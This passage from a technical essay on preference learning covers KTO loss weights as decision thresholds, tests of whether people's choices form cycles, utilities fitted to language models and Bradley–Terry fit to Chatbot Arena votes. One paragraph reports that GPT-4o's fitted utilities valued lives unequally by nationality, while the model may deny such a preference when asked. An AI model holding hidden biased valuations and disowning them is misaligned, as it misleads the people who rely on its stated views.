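pλ_D(1 − s) + (1 − p)λ_U·s = pλ_D + [(1 − p)λ_U − pλ_D]·s.

Training lowers this loss by raising s if the bracket is negative and by lowering s if it is positive, so the model learns to favour the response when

p > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U).

This is the threshold formula for treating a patient, with λ_U as the cost of a false alarm (favouring a bad response) and λ_D as the cost of a miss (suppressing a good one). With equal weights, a response needs approval from more than half of its raters to be favoured. If λ_U is four times λ_D, it needs more than 80 per cent. The same bracketed expression appears in Ethayarajh and colleagues' proof that, with equal weights, KTO shifts the model towards the response the majority prefers. They warn that siding with the majority conflicts with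 many theories of fairness.

Despite the method's name, both weights are 1 by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it usually worked best to give the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times as much total weight as the undesirable ones, the opposite of loss aversion. For tasks such as preventing toxic language, they suggest giving the undesirable examples more weight. In one experiment they discarded 90 per cent of the desirable examples and set λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1. To be favoured, a response then needs approval in 7 per cent of the remaining ratings, which corresponds to 43 per cent of the original ones. A factor of 10 in λ_D makes up for the discarded examples, and the remaining factor of 1.33 implies that suppressing a good response is 1.33 times as bad as favouring a bad one.

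The ratio can affect performance considerably, and a developer who keeps the default weights is still choosing one. With λ_U fixed at 1, a model trained with λ_D = 1 scored 52.6 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 30.5 per cent at λ_D = 0.5 and 45.3 per cent at λ_D = 2.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues for giving more weight to negative ratings because a thumbs-down excludes a whole region of responses, while a thumbs-up only weakly indicates one good response. But a rating is informative about other responses only if the learner assumes that similar responses deserve similar ratings, and then a thumbs-up is informative about a region too. If a clinician treats patients above a certain threshold, an untreated patient at 18 per cent and a treated one at 22 per cent narrow the range of possible thresholds equally. The settings that worked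 best for KTO do not support the paper's argument either.

KTO learns well from ratings alone. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that it matched or exceeded direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs comparisons, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Human judges preferred KTO's responses over reference answers in 72.9 per cent of cases, against 62.1 per cent for DPO. One possible reason is that KTO learns little from examples for which s is already close to 0 or 1. Many of these may be mislabelled, but some may be difficult examples that the model should learn from.

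Later methods keep some form of the two weights. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies them to models that do not write text strictly from left to right, and *MR-Align* (2025) uses them to train models to be factual. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1 as the default for both, but notes that developers can set the weight for undesirable responses higher.

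Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the ratings as an ordinary classification problem. The model's r, minus a reference point, serves as the log-odds of a thumbs-up. For a response with a share p of thumbs-up, weights w_D and w_U and no constraint from other responses, the loss is smallest when

r − reference point = ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(w_D/w_U).

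The weights therefore add the same constant to every score, and the score is zero at the same threshold as in KTO. But once p passes the threshold, KTO pushes a response as far as it can in one direction, while this method gives higher scores to responses with higher approval. It needs no comparisons or stated costs, but it still learns a number for every response. Jung and colleagues also prove that the classification loss is always larger than the direct preference optimisation loss on the same pairs, so a small classification loss guarantees that the other loss is small too.

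Their method also changes the effective cost ratio from one kind of prompt to another. If a model writes well but programs badly, most of its thumbs-up come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down from programming prompts. To correct for this, Jung and colleagues multiply the weight of each thumbs-down by the share of thumbs-up that come from its kind of prompt, divided by the share of thumbs-down that do. If writing prompts make up 80 per cent of the thumbs-up and 20 per cent of the thumbs-down, and programming prompts make up the rest, the weight of a thumbs-down is multiplied by 4 for writing and by 1/4 for programming. The model then learns to favour a response if its approval is above the average for prompts of that kind, so it may favour a program that 40 per cent of users like but not an essay that 60 per cent like.

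However, a weight in the objective does not always move the boundary. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model to one user by treating that user's texts as thumbs-up and other people's texts as thumbs-down. Since other people's texts also contain much that the user would like, the method subtracts a share α of the user's own texts from the negative examples and multiplies what is left by 1/(1 − α). This factor, 1.67 when α is 0.4, would on its own act like a higher cost for false alarms, but the subtraction keeps the boundary in place. If the user writes a certain kind of text with frequency t and other people write it with frequency a, the corrected negative weight is (a − αt)/(1 − α), which is smaller than t exactly when a is smaller than t. Whatever α is, an otherwise unconstrained model learns to favour the texts that this user writes more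 often than others do, and the correction changes only how strongly it favours them.

### When no single cost ratio fits

Learning a threshold "without costs" can only mean that nobody stated the costs, because any fixed threshold on correct probabilities, strictly between 0 and 1, matches some cost ratio. This is true whether the developer got the threshold from a cap, from labels or by guessing. For example, a threshold of 25 per cent implies that a missed case is three times as bad as a false alarm, even if the developer would reject that ratio.

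A boundary that shifts between contexts need not match any single ratio of costs. Suppose the hospital with the 6.25 per cent cap opens a second site, also with 3,200 patients, but with probabilities of illness spread evenly between 0 and 50 per cent. Of these patients, 800 are ill, so the cap allows 50 missed cases, which puts the threshold at 12.5 per cent instead of the first site's 25. These thresholds imply that a missed case is seven times as bad as a false alarm at the second site, but three times as bad at the first.

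| | Threshold | Missed cases | Share of the ill missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First site, same cap | 25% | 100 | 6.25% | 900 |
| Second site, same cap | 12.5% | 50 | 6.25% | 1,650 |
| First site, common threshold | 17.7% | 50 | 3.1% | 1,084 |
| Second site, common threshold | 17.7% | 100 | 12.5% | 1,369 |

A common threshold of 17.7 per cent misses 150 patients across the two sites, the same number as the caps, but causes 97 fewer false alarms. Someone who thinks a missed case is equally bad at both sites, and adds up the harm from all errors, should therefore prefer the common threshold. But it would make an ill patient at the second site four times as likely to be missed as one at the first. A hospital that owes all its ill patients the same protection has a reason to keep the caps, and no fixed weight per error can express that reason.

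A defender of cost functions could assign a ratio of 3 to the first site and 7 to the second. This reproduces the decisions, but only until the mix of patients changes. If the second site began to see the same mix as the first, its ratio would have to fall from 7 to 3, even though nobody had changed their view of how bad a missed case is. Separate ratios are more informative when they depend on something that makes an error worse, such as the size of a fraudulent payment, because a learner can then use them to predict decisions in circumstances it has not seen.

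## Experiments on whether people and language models choose as if they had a utility

A utility or cost ratio is useful to a learner if it predicts decisions the learner has not yet seen. Whether any utility can do this depends on the people making the decisions. Psychologists have mostly tested this by looking for cycles in people's preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), which no utility can represent.

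### Tversky's gambles

The best-known test is by Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, who designed five gambles to provoke cycles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the payoff as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The discs for neighbouring gambles looked almost alike, while the 25-cent difference in payoff was obvious. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger payoff when they compared neighbouring gambles, but the better chance of winning when they compared a with e. Anyone who does both prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

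Eighteen Harvard undergraduates attended a screening session. The eight who showed signs of this pattern came back once a week for five weeks, and each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One participant chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent. The majority choices of six participants contained a cycle, and for five of them Tversky's statistical test rejected chance as the explanation.

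In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with different scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. Fifteen of 36 students passed a similar screening. Their choices formed cycles in 31 per cent of the triples of applicants they compared, against the 20 per cent Tversky would have expected from noisy but transitive preferences. None had noticed the cycles, and one said on seeing the record, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

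Because Tversky screened the participants, neither experiment shows how common cycles are. Cycles also depend on how far apart the options are. In a new sample of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the chances of winning differed by twice as much.

### Cycles or changing preferences

A person whose preferences change can produce the same frequencies without having a cyclic preference. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an adviser who lets her student name two meeting places and picks the nearer one. She teaches in a different place on each of three days, so the order from nearest to farthest changes: alumni centre, library, coffee shop on Monday; library, coffee shop, alumni centre on Wednesday; and coffee shop, alumni centre, library on Friday. These rankings have the same pattern as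 the three that produced a majority cycle among annotators. Over many weeks she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time, although her ranking is transitive every day.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore let a person's ranking vary from one choice to the next and require only that each ranking be transitive. This still limits the frequencies. Give a ranking one point if it puts x above y and another if it puts y above z, and take one away if it puts x above z. A ranking that earns both points must also lose one, so no ranking scores more than 1. The average over any mixture of rankings cannot exceed 1 either, which gives the triangle inequality:

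P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The adviser's frequencies give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. If someone chooses x over y and y over z 90 per cent of the time each, a mixture of transitive rankings can explain her choices only if she chooses x over z at least 80 per cent of the time.

Tversky's participant described above chose a over c 70 per cent of the time and c over e 60 per cent. For a, c and e, the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is over the limit. But with 20 choices per pair, the excess is three choices out of 60. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all her comparisons together and found that chance could easily explain the excess (p = 0.34). Six of the eight participants exceeded some limit, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount.

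They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened undergraduates. Each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in three sets, one of which was Tversky's with payoffs adjusted for inflation. Only two of the 54 sets of choices broke the limits significantly, and both came from the same person. This was not simply because the test was weak, since it detected 77 per cent of 1,000 simulated patterns of choice that no mixture of transitive rankings could produce.

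Regenwetter and colleagues also object to requiring participants to choose. A participant who is indifferent between several gambles, or cannot rank them, will split her choices about evenly, and such splits can easily produce a majority cycle by chance.

### Why choice frequencies are not enough

The triangle inequality test also misses some cases. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) describes two hypothetical people who each compare A, B and C in 100 rounds.

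| Choices in one round | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 33 rounds | 0 |
| A over B, C over B, C over A | 33 rounds | 0 |
| B over A, B over C, C over A | 34 rounds | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 rounds |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 rounds |
| Total for A over B | 66% | 66% |
| Total for B over C | 67% | 66% |
| Total for C over A | 67% | 66% |

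The first person's choices are transitive in every round and the second person's are cyclic in every round, yet their totals are almost identical, and both sets of totals satisfy the triangle inequality. Researchers who look only at the totals could not tell the two people apart, even with more rounds.

Birnbaum's remedy is to keep the choices from each round together and ask every question twice per round. If a person's preferences are fixed during a round and she errs with probability e on each answer, she contradicts herself on a repeated question with probability 2e(1 − e), so contradictions in 32 per cent of rounds imply an error rate of 20 per cent. Once researchers know the error rates, they can estimate how many cyclic rounds result from errors. Tversky's data no longer exist in a form that allows this analysis. Despite the dispute over method, Birnbaum agrees with Regenwetter and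 colleagues that the published evidence for cycles is weak.

Response times provide another kind of evidence. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) assume that the strength of a person's preference between x and y varies from moment to moment, and that the person chooses faster when the preference is stronger. The choices made within t seconds are therefore those where the strength exceeded a certain level. If, for every t, the person picks x at least as often as y within t seconds, then preferences for x exceed any given strength at least as often as preferences for y do. On average, the person therefore likes x at least as much as y.

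This can rule out changing preferences as well as unbiased noise. If the strengths come from a utility that varies from moment to moment, the average strength for x over y is the average utility of x minus that of y, and such differences cannot form a cycle.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments, in which 60 and 30 people chose repeatedly between simple gambles. It determined 57 per cent of the preferences in the first experiment and 77 per cent in the second. For the average participant, 19 per cent of the loops of gambles in which the method determined every preference were cycles in the first experiment, and 14 per cent in the second. Across participants, this share ranged from almost none to half.

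This is the strongest evidence for cycles, but it depends on people choosing faster when their preference is stronger. On Wednesdays, when the adviser picks the library over the alumni centre, the alumni centre is the farthest of the three places, so the difference is large and she should answer quickly. On Mondays and Fridays, when she picks the alumni centre over the library, the difference is smaller and she should answer more slowly. Her fastest choices favour the library, so the method does not yield a preference for the alumni centre. If she answered equally fast every day, the method would produce a false cycle.

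### How close people come to some utility

A learner may be able to use a utility that only approximately fits a person's choices. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) measured how close people come to choosing as if they had a utility. They asked 1,182 Dutch adults to divide points between two accounts 25 times, at varying exchange rates. Each account was equally likely to be the one that paid out, so every division was a choice between gambles.

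Afriat's condition is either met or not, so Choi and colleagues used an index that measures how far every budget has to shrink before the contradictions disappear. In the earlier example of apples and oranges, the inconsistent shopper twice spent $5 on one basket when the other cost $4. If we treat each budget as $4, the basket she rejected each time would have used the whole budget, and the contradiction disappears. Her score is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. A shopper with no contradictions scores 1.

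The Dutch participants averaged 0.881. In an earlier laboratory study at Berkeley, 93 students and staff averaged 0.954 despite facing a harder test, with 50 budgets. Within the Dutch sample, Choi and colleagues found that older participants scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people on high incomes. A learner that fits a utility to everybody will therefore describe some groups less accurately than others.

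Someone can get a high score without choosing sensibly. A person who puts every point into the first account scores 1, even though she could often have had more points in the second account with the same chance of a payout. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. Someone who cares only about the money should be consistent across both versions, since the accounts are equally likely to pay. With the mirror images included, the average score fell to 0.733, so much of the apparent consistency came from choices that treated two equivalent accounts differently.

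The score seems to reflect how people make decisions outside the experiment. People who scored one standard deviation higher had, on average, 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth than others with similar incomes, education and family circumstances. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of general decision-making ability, although the correlation could have other explanations.

### Violations of independence

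The budget experiment tests whether some utility fits people's choices between whole gambles, but it does not test independence, the axiom that lets a learner calculate the value of a new gamble from its prizes. Experiments on independence often test for the common ratio effect. For example, a person may prefer $30 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $40, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $40 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. If u(0) = 0, the first preference requires u(30) > 0.8·u(40). The second requires 0.2·u(40) > 0.25·u(30), or equivalently 0.8·u(40) > u(30), which contradicts the first.

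Noise in people's choices can produce part of this effect even if nobody's underlying preferences violate independence. Suppose people follow the Bradley–Terry model with expected utility as the score, and 80 per cent of them take the certain $30. The log-odds of taking it are then ln 4, about 1.39. The second pair of gambles divides both chances by four, so the difference in expected utility and the log-odds are also divided by four. At log-odds of 0.35, only 59 per cent take the safer gamble, and the share who choose the riskier one rises from 20 to 41 per cent.

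Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues tested this explanation in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, using a new experiment and a method that does not depend on how noise affects choices. They still found that people's preferences systematically show the common ratio effect and the common consequence effect (Allais's pattern). The evidence against averaging is therefore firmer than the evidence for cycles.

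### Judging short stretches of behaviour

Developers who train robots or game-playing programs often show people two short clips and ask which is better. They usually assume that people add up the rewards in each clip and that the difference between the totals determines the log-odds of preferring one clip to the other. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same starting point.

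Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, offer a third formula, the bootstrapped return, which adds the rewards in the clip to the person's estimate of the rewards that will follow. The table shows how the formulas can give conflicting results for three clips of a patient's treatment. It assumes that each action's outcome is certain, rewards are not discounted, and the person's estimates of the future are correct.

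| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best return available from the start | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Reward during the clip | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Value of the patient's condition at the end | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Bootstrapped return | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In clip 1, the patient takes an unpleasant drug and improves greatly. In clip 2, the clinician misses the chance to give the drug. In clip 3, the patient is much sicker from the start but gets the best available care. Ranking by summed reward puts clip 2 first. Ranking by regret ties clips 1 and 3 ahead of clip 2, because the clinician made no mistake in clip 1 or clip 3. Ranking by bootstrapped return puts clip 1 first and clip 3 last.

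Knox and colleagues taught people the payoffs in a grid-based driving game and then asked them to choose between pairs of short drives. Regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did. Because the experimenters had taught participants the payoffs, the result is about how people turn known rewards into judgments. It does not show that people bring a reward function of their own to other tasks.

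The choice of formula affects the reward a learner infers. If people prefer clip 1 because the patient ends up healthier, a learner that assumes summed reward must attribute the preference to what happened during the clip. It may assign positive reward to taking an unpleasant drug in itself, and then prescribe the drug to patients who would not benefit from it.

Regret avoids this mistake but relies on people knowing what the best behaviour would achieve. A reviewer who wrongly thinks the drug in clip 1 does not work will reject the clip even though she wants the patient to recover. Marklund and Van Roy prove, from a set of axioms, that a learner using the bootstrapped return can separate such mistaken beliefs from the person's goals, whereas a learner using regret needs the beliefs to be correct. Their learner also recovers a suitable reward from people who judge by summed reward. All three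 formulas still assume that a reward function exists, so comparing them cannot test that assumption.

### Utilities fitted to language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions about their preferences, which makes them convenient subjects for such tests. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included the model receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. For each pair, the model had to choose the outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B".

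They then fitted a utility to each model's answers. The utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next, with a normal distribution that has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This exceeds one half exactly when μ(x) is greater than μ(y), so the formula leaves no room for majority cycles.

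Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were cyclic, compared with a quarter if each choice were made by coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require the utility of a lottery to equal the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability, and more capable models came closer to this.

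The fitted utilities also imply exchange rates between outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues described the utility of saving N lives in a country by a·ln N + b, with a and b estimated separately for each country. If a is 1 for two countries and b is higher by ln 10 for one of them, one life there has the same utility as ten in the other. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, they calculated that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones, although they note that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

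### Option order, wording and the chance to decline

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers. This stops a bias toward the first option from favouring either outcome, but it also hides the size of that bias. If a model always answers "A", each outcome wins half the time, and the fit treats the model as indifferent. A model that picks an outcome every time when it comes first and 60 per cent of the time when it comes second averages 80 per cent, the same as a model that picks it 80 per cent of the time in either position. Averaging over different wordings of a question similarly hides how much the wording affects the answers.

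*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats a model's answers as stable preferences only if, among other conditions, they do not depend on how the options are labeled. The test uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer, so it does not need repeated samples. The model must be equally likely to choose an outcome whichever label it has, and a model that is indifferent must give each label half of the probability. The paper also measures how much of the probability falls on the permitted answers. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, "B" 0.15 and other replies 0.40. Counting only the permitted answers turns this into a three-to-one preference for "A", though the model often would not have chosen either option.

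Forced choices can hide gaps in a model's preferences, as they can in a person's. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the greater decisiveness of large models as a sign that their preferences are complete, but their prompt did not let a model answer that it could not rank the outcomes. *Mind the Gap: How Elicitation Protocols Shape the Stated-Revealed Preference Gap in Language Models* (2026) lets a model respond to moral dilemmas with "Equal" if both actions are equally valid, or "Depends" if it cannot decide. The paper excludes these answers when ranking the model's values and reports their frequency separately.

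Interpreting the ranking requires knowing how often the model answers "Depends". If it picks an action in 40 dilemmas out of 100 and answers "Depends" in the rest, a utility might predict all 40 choices perfectly and still cover less than half of the dilemmas. "Equal" is compatible with a utility. "Depends" is not if it reflects a lasting inability to rank the actions, but it may just mean that the dilemma leaves out a detail that matters.

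### From answers to actions

Even a utility that predicted every answer, in any order and wording, might not influence what the model does in other tasks. Mazeika and colleagues began to test this with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But a model that names a painting is still only stating a preference, and it gives up nothing by doing so.

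Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to the forced choices of seven models, in the same way as Mazeika and colleagues. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices overall, and at least 88 per cent for every model on every topic.

The models then wrote competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. For every task, each model wrote one entry for an outcome near the top of its own ranking and one for an outcome near the bottom. A panel of three language models compared the entries without seeing the outcomes tied to them.

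If the fitted utilities acted as incentives, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have been better. They won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that produced a winner (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is indistinguishable from an even split. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

The judges could detect better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for effort to the prompt, the entries won 76.8 per cent of the time. Telling a model that it was "world-class" at the task, rather than "skilled", gave a win rate of 61.2 per cent. The promised outcome could also matter, as entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no cause attached.

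A model could maximise a utility and still produce this result. If extra effort has no downside for the model, it should do its best for any outcome that is better than no funding, however low that outcome ranks. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the plea for effort shows that the models were not already doing their best, and promising a preferred outcome did not improve on promising nothing. But a model may also doubt that the sponsor exists, or that a better essay would change anything. The experiment shows that these utilities do not predict how well the models work, but it does not show whether they would predict choices in which a model had to give up one outcome to get another. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how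 well they performed tasks.

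## Tests of how well a single score fits real preference data

Developers of language models rarely have repeated answers from one person, which the experiments on cycles relied on. Instead, they fit one score per option to a large collection of votes, usually from many people. These scores may predict the votes well even if some voters have no utility function.

### Separating cycles from noise

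In the earlier example, annotators choose A over B 75 per cent of the time, B over C 67 per cent and A over C 75 per cent. The log-odds around the loop sum to 0.69 instead of zero. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the least-squares scores miss each pair's log-odds by a third of this sum.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed log-odds | 1.10 | 0.69 | −1.10 | 0.69 |
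| Part that scores explain | 0.87 | 0.46 | −1.33 | 0 |
| Cyclic part | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The squares of the observed log-odds sum to 2.89 and the squares of the cyclic part sum to 0.16, so the cyclic share is 5.5 per cent. The method is the same with more options, except that pairs with more votes get more weight.

A researcher can estimate how much cyclicity chance alone would produce by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, using them to simulate many datasets with the same number of votes on each pair, and calculating the cyclic share of each. Because the simulated votes are generated from a single score per option, any cycles in them are due to chance.

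### The Chatbot Arena votes

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* applies this method to 57,477 votes on 64 language models from Chatbot Arena. The paper drops ties, which make up 31 per cent of the votes, and keeps only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest group of models linked by such pairs contains 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The group's cyclic share is 4.2 per cent, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in the simulated datasets (p = 0.008). Only one in twenty simulated datasets exceeded 3.5 per cent.

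A second calculation shows how much the misfit matters. Twice the difference in log-likelihood between the observed win rates and the best Bradley–Terry fit is 70.6. If the model were correct, chance alone would make this about 43, the number of pairs minus the number of free scores. Dividing 70.6 by 2 × 15,001 × ln 2 gives a loss of 0.0034 bits per vote. Subtracting 43 first, to correct for chance, gives the earlier figure of 0.0013 bits.

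The test rejects exact Bradley–Terry scores, but using them for these averages introduces only a small error, equivalent to about 2 percentage points in a win rate near 50 per cent. The average pair has about 200 votes, so its observed win rate already has a standard error of 3.5 points. The test also does not show whether any majorities form a cycle, since log-odds can fail to add up even when every majority agrees with one ranking.

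A single score can fit the results of competitive games much less well. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) compares Bradley–Terry with a more flexible model that allows cycles. On matches in the strategy game StarCraft II, Bradley–Terry predicted 71.3 per cent of results and the flexible model 76.6 per cent. The flexible model estimated that in 70 per cent of triples of players, one player did at least as well against the stronger of the other two as against the weaker, which is impossible under Bradley–Terry. On tennis matches, Bradley–Terry did slightly better, predicting 65.8 per cent of results compared with 65.2 per cent for the flexible model.

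The rejection of a single score for the Arena votes is not very secure. It holds when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). But when ties count as half a win for each side, the p-value rises to 0.06, and the excess in the cyclic share is no longer significant if pairs with fewer votes are also included. The excess is largest for coding prompts, where the cyclic share is 8.1 per cent against 4.5 expected (p = 0.088), and absent for mathematical ones. The paper suggests that code is hard to evaluate, so voters' attention varies more. But mathematical answers also take effort to check, so this pattern only weakly supports the explanation.

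The simulation also assumes that votes are independent. In *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, a Bradley–Terry test detected differences between equally good options in 59 per cent of simulated datasets, instead of the intended 5 per cent, when each pair had nine judgments and the correlation between judgments of the same pair was 0.10. Such correlation multiplies the variance of a pair's vote count by 1 + (votes − 1) × correlation. With 200 votes per pair, a correlation of only 0.003 would raise the misfit expected from chance from 43 to about 69, almost the observed figure. Votes could be this correlated if, for example, the visitors who happened to judge one pair of models asked similar questions.

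Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, also found that the fit depends on which models are included. They estimated scores from part of the Arena votes, compared the predictions with the rest, and repeated this for many random splits. If a single score per model were correct, the mismatch should exceed their threshold in 5 per cent of splits. It did so in about 10 per cent of splits with a handful of the most frequently compared models, and in about 60 per cent with 21 models. Some of this misfit may come from a preference for whichever answer appears first, rather than from cycles. Makur and Singh recorded the order of the answers, and a single score predicts the same win rate in either order, so any such preference would count as misfit.

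### Evidence that a score exists

A test that fails to reject a single score is only weak evidence that one fits, because the data may be too sparse to reveal a poor fit. *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* instead tests whether scores explain more of the variation than they would if the winner of each comparison were random. For eight models in the LLaMA family, with 2,684 votes grouped by language, one set of scores explained 79.8 per cent of the variation, against 26.4 per cent expected by chance. None of 199,999 random reassignments of the winners produced scores that explained as much.

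In a comparison of two models from the Pythia family, one won 109 of 164 votes, and a standard test easily rejects the hypothesis that they are equally good. But the votes covered nine languages, and the preferred model varied by language. When each language counted equally, a single score difference explained only 7 per cent of the variation. A test for cycles could not have detected this, because two models cannot form a cycle.

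A model that fits the data well overall can still give an unreliable winner. Among 20,670 votes on English prompts, the same paper found 139 whose removal moved the top Bradley–Terry score from GPT-4 to Claude Instant. These votes were selected for their influence, and removing 139 at random would be much less likely to change the winner. Still, a developer who only wants the best option may need to worry more about a few influential votes than about cycles.

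### What a fitted score recovers when the model is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones. They measure closeness by the expected number of bits lost per comparison. Pairs that people compare more often count for more, so when no scores can match the true probabilities exactly, the scores that training finds depend on which comparisons the developer collects. This is why comparing A with B more often could reverse their order in the earlier attention example.

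One test changed a set of Bradley–Terry probabilities so that no scores fit exactly but the closest scores stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached the same target whether or not the Bradley–Terry model was correct. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was correct, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when it was wrong. More data therefore gives a more precise estimate of the closest scores, but cannot remove the error that arises when no scores fit the probabilities exactly.

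Pukdee and colleagues also show that a single score can fit preference data perfectly without reflecting anyone's utility. Suppose a developer creates comparisons by drawing the "preferred" response from a good language model and the "rejected" one, independently, from a bad model. The good model gives answer A 60 per cent of the time and answer B 30 per cent, while the bad model gives A 20 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. A pair with A preferred to B then appears with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the reverse with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The odds are 3, which equals the ratio of 0.6/0.2 to 0.3/0.3. The same calculation works for every pair. If each answer's score is the logarithm of how many times likelier the good model is to give it than the bad model, the scores fit the data exactly, even though no one has compared the answers. If the developer instead makes each preferred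 response by editing the rejected one, the two responses are not independent and an exact score may not exist.

A reward model can predict preferences poorly even when a single score determines them. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on the same comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of general-purpose prompts and responses. The correct answers came from a reward model described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which gives each response one score, so the preferences could not contain a cycle. Accuracy still ranged from 74.0 per cent after training on HH-RLHF to 82.2 per cent after training on UltraFeedback itself. HH-RLHF focuses more on safety, so its comparisons give less information about the differences that matter in the test.

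### How much detail the score can use

A reward model can only give two responses different scores if its internal features distinguish them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses this to divide a reward model's excess loss (its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor) into two parts. One part comes from the information lost when the features treat different responses as identical. The other comes from the difference between the win rates the scores predict and the actual win rates, after the actual rates are averaged over responses the features don't distinguish.

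In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. If the features cannot distinguish A from C, then A and C beat B half the time on average. Equal scores fit that average exactly, so the features cause the entire loss of 0.082 bits per comparison. If the features distinguish all three responses, the best scores are still equal and the loss is still 0.082 bits, but the cycle causes all of it.

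The paper measured both the loss from missing detail and the loss from irreconcilable preferences on three real datasets: Jester (joke ratings), Sushi (people's rankings of sushi types) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot conversations). As the features became more detailed, the first loss fell and the second rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

If the finer features include the coarser ones, extra detail cannot raise the lowest possible loss on the same data, because a reward model can ignore the detail and keep its earlier scores. If the loss is lowest at an intermediate level of detail, there must be another cause, such as training that stopped before reaching the best scores, or finer features that do not contain the coarser ones. The split does show that a reward model with crude features can appear to have no problem with cycles only because those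 features do not capture them.

### Cycles among responses to one prompt

Each Arena voter compares two answers to one prompt, but the test averages the votes over many prompts. A reward model has to rank answers to the same prompt, and averaging can hide cycles in people's preferences among those answers. Suppose majorities prefer model A's answers to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's on half of the prompts, and prefer the opposite by the same margins on the other half. Every average is then an even split, and equal scores for the three models fit the averages perfectly.

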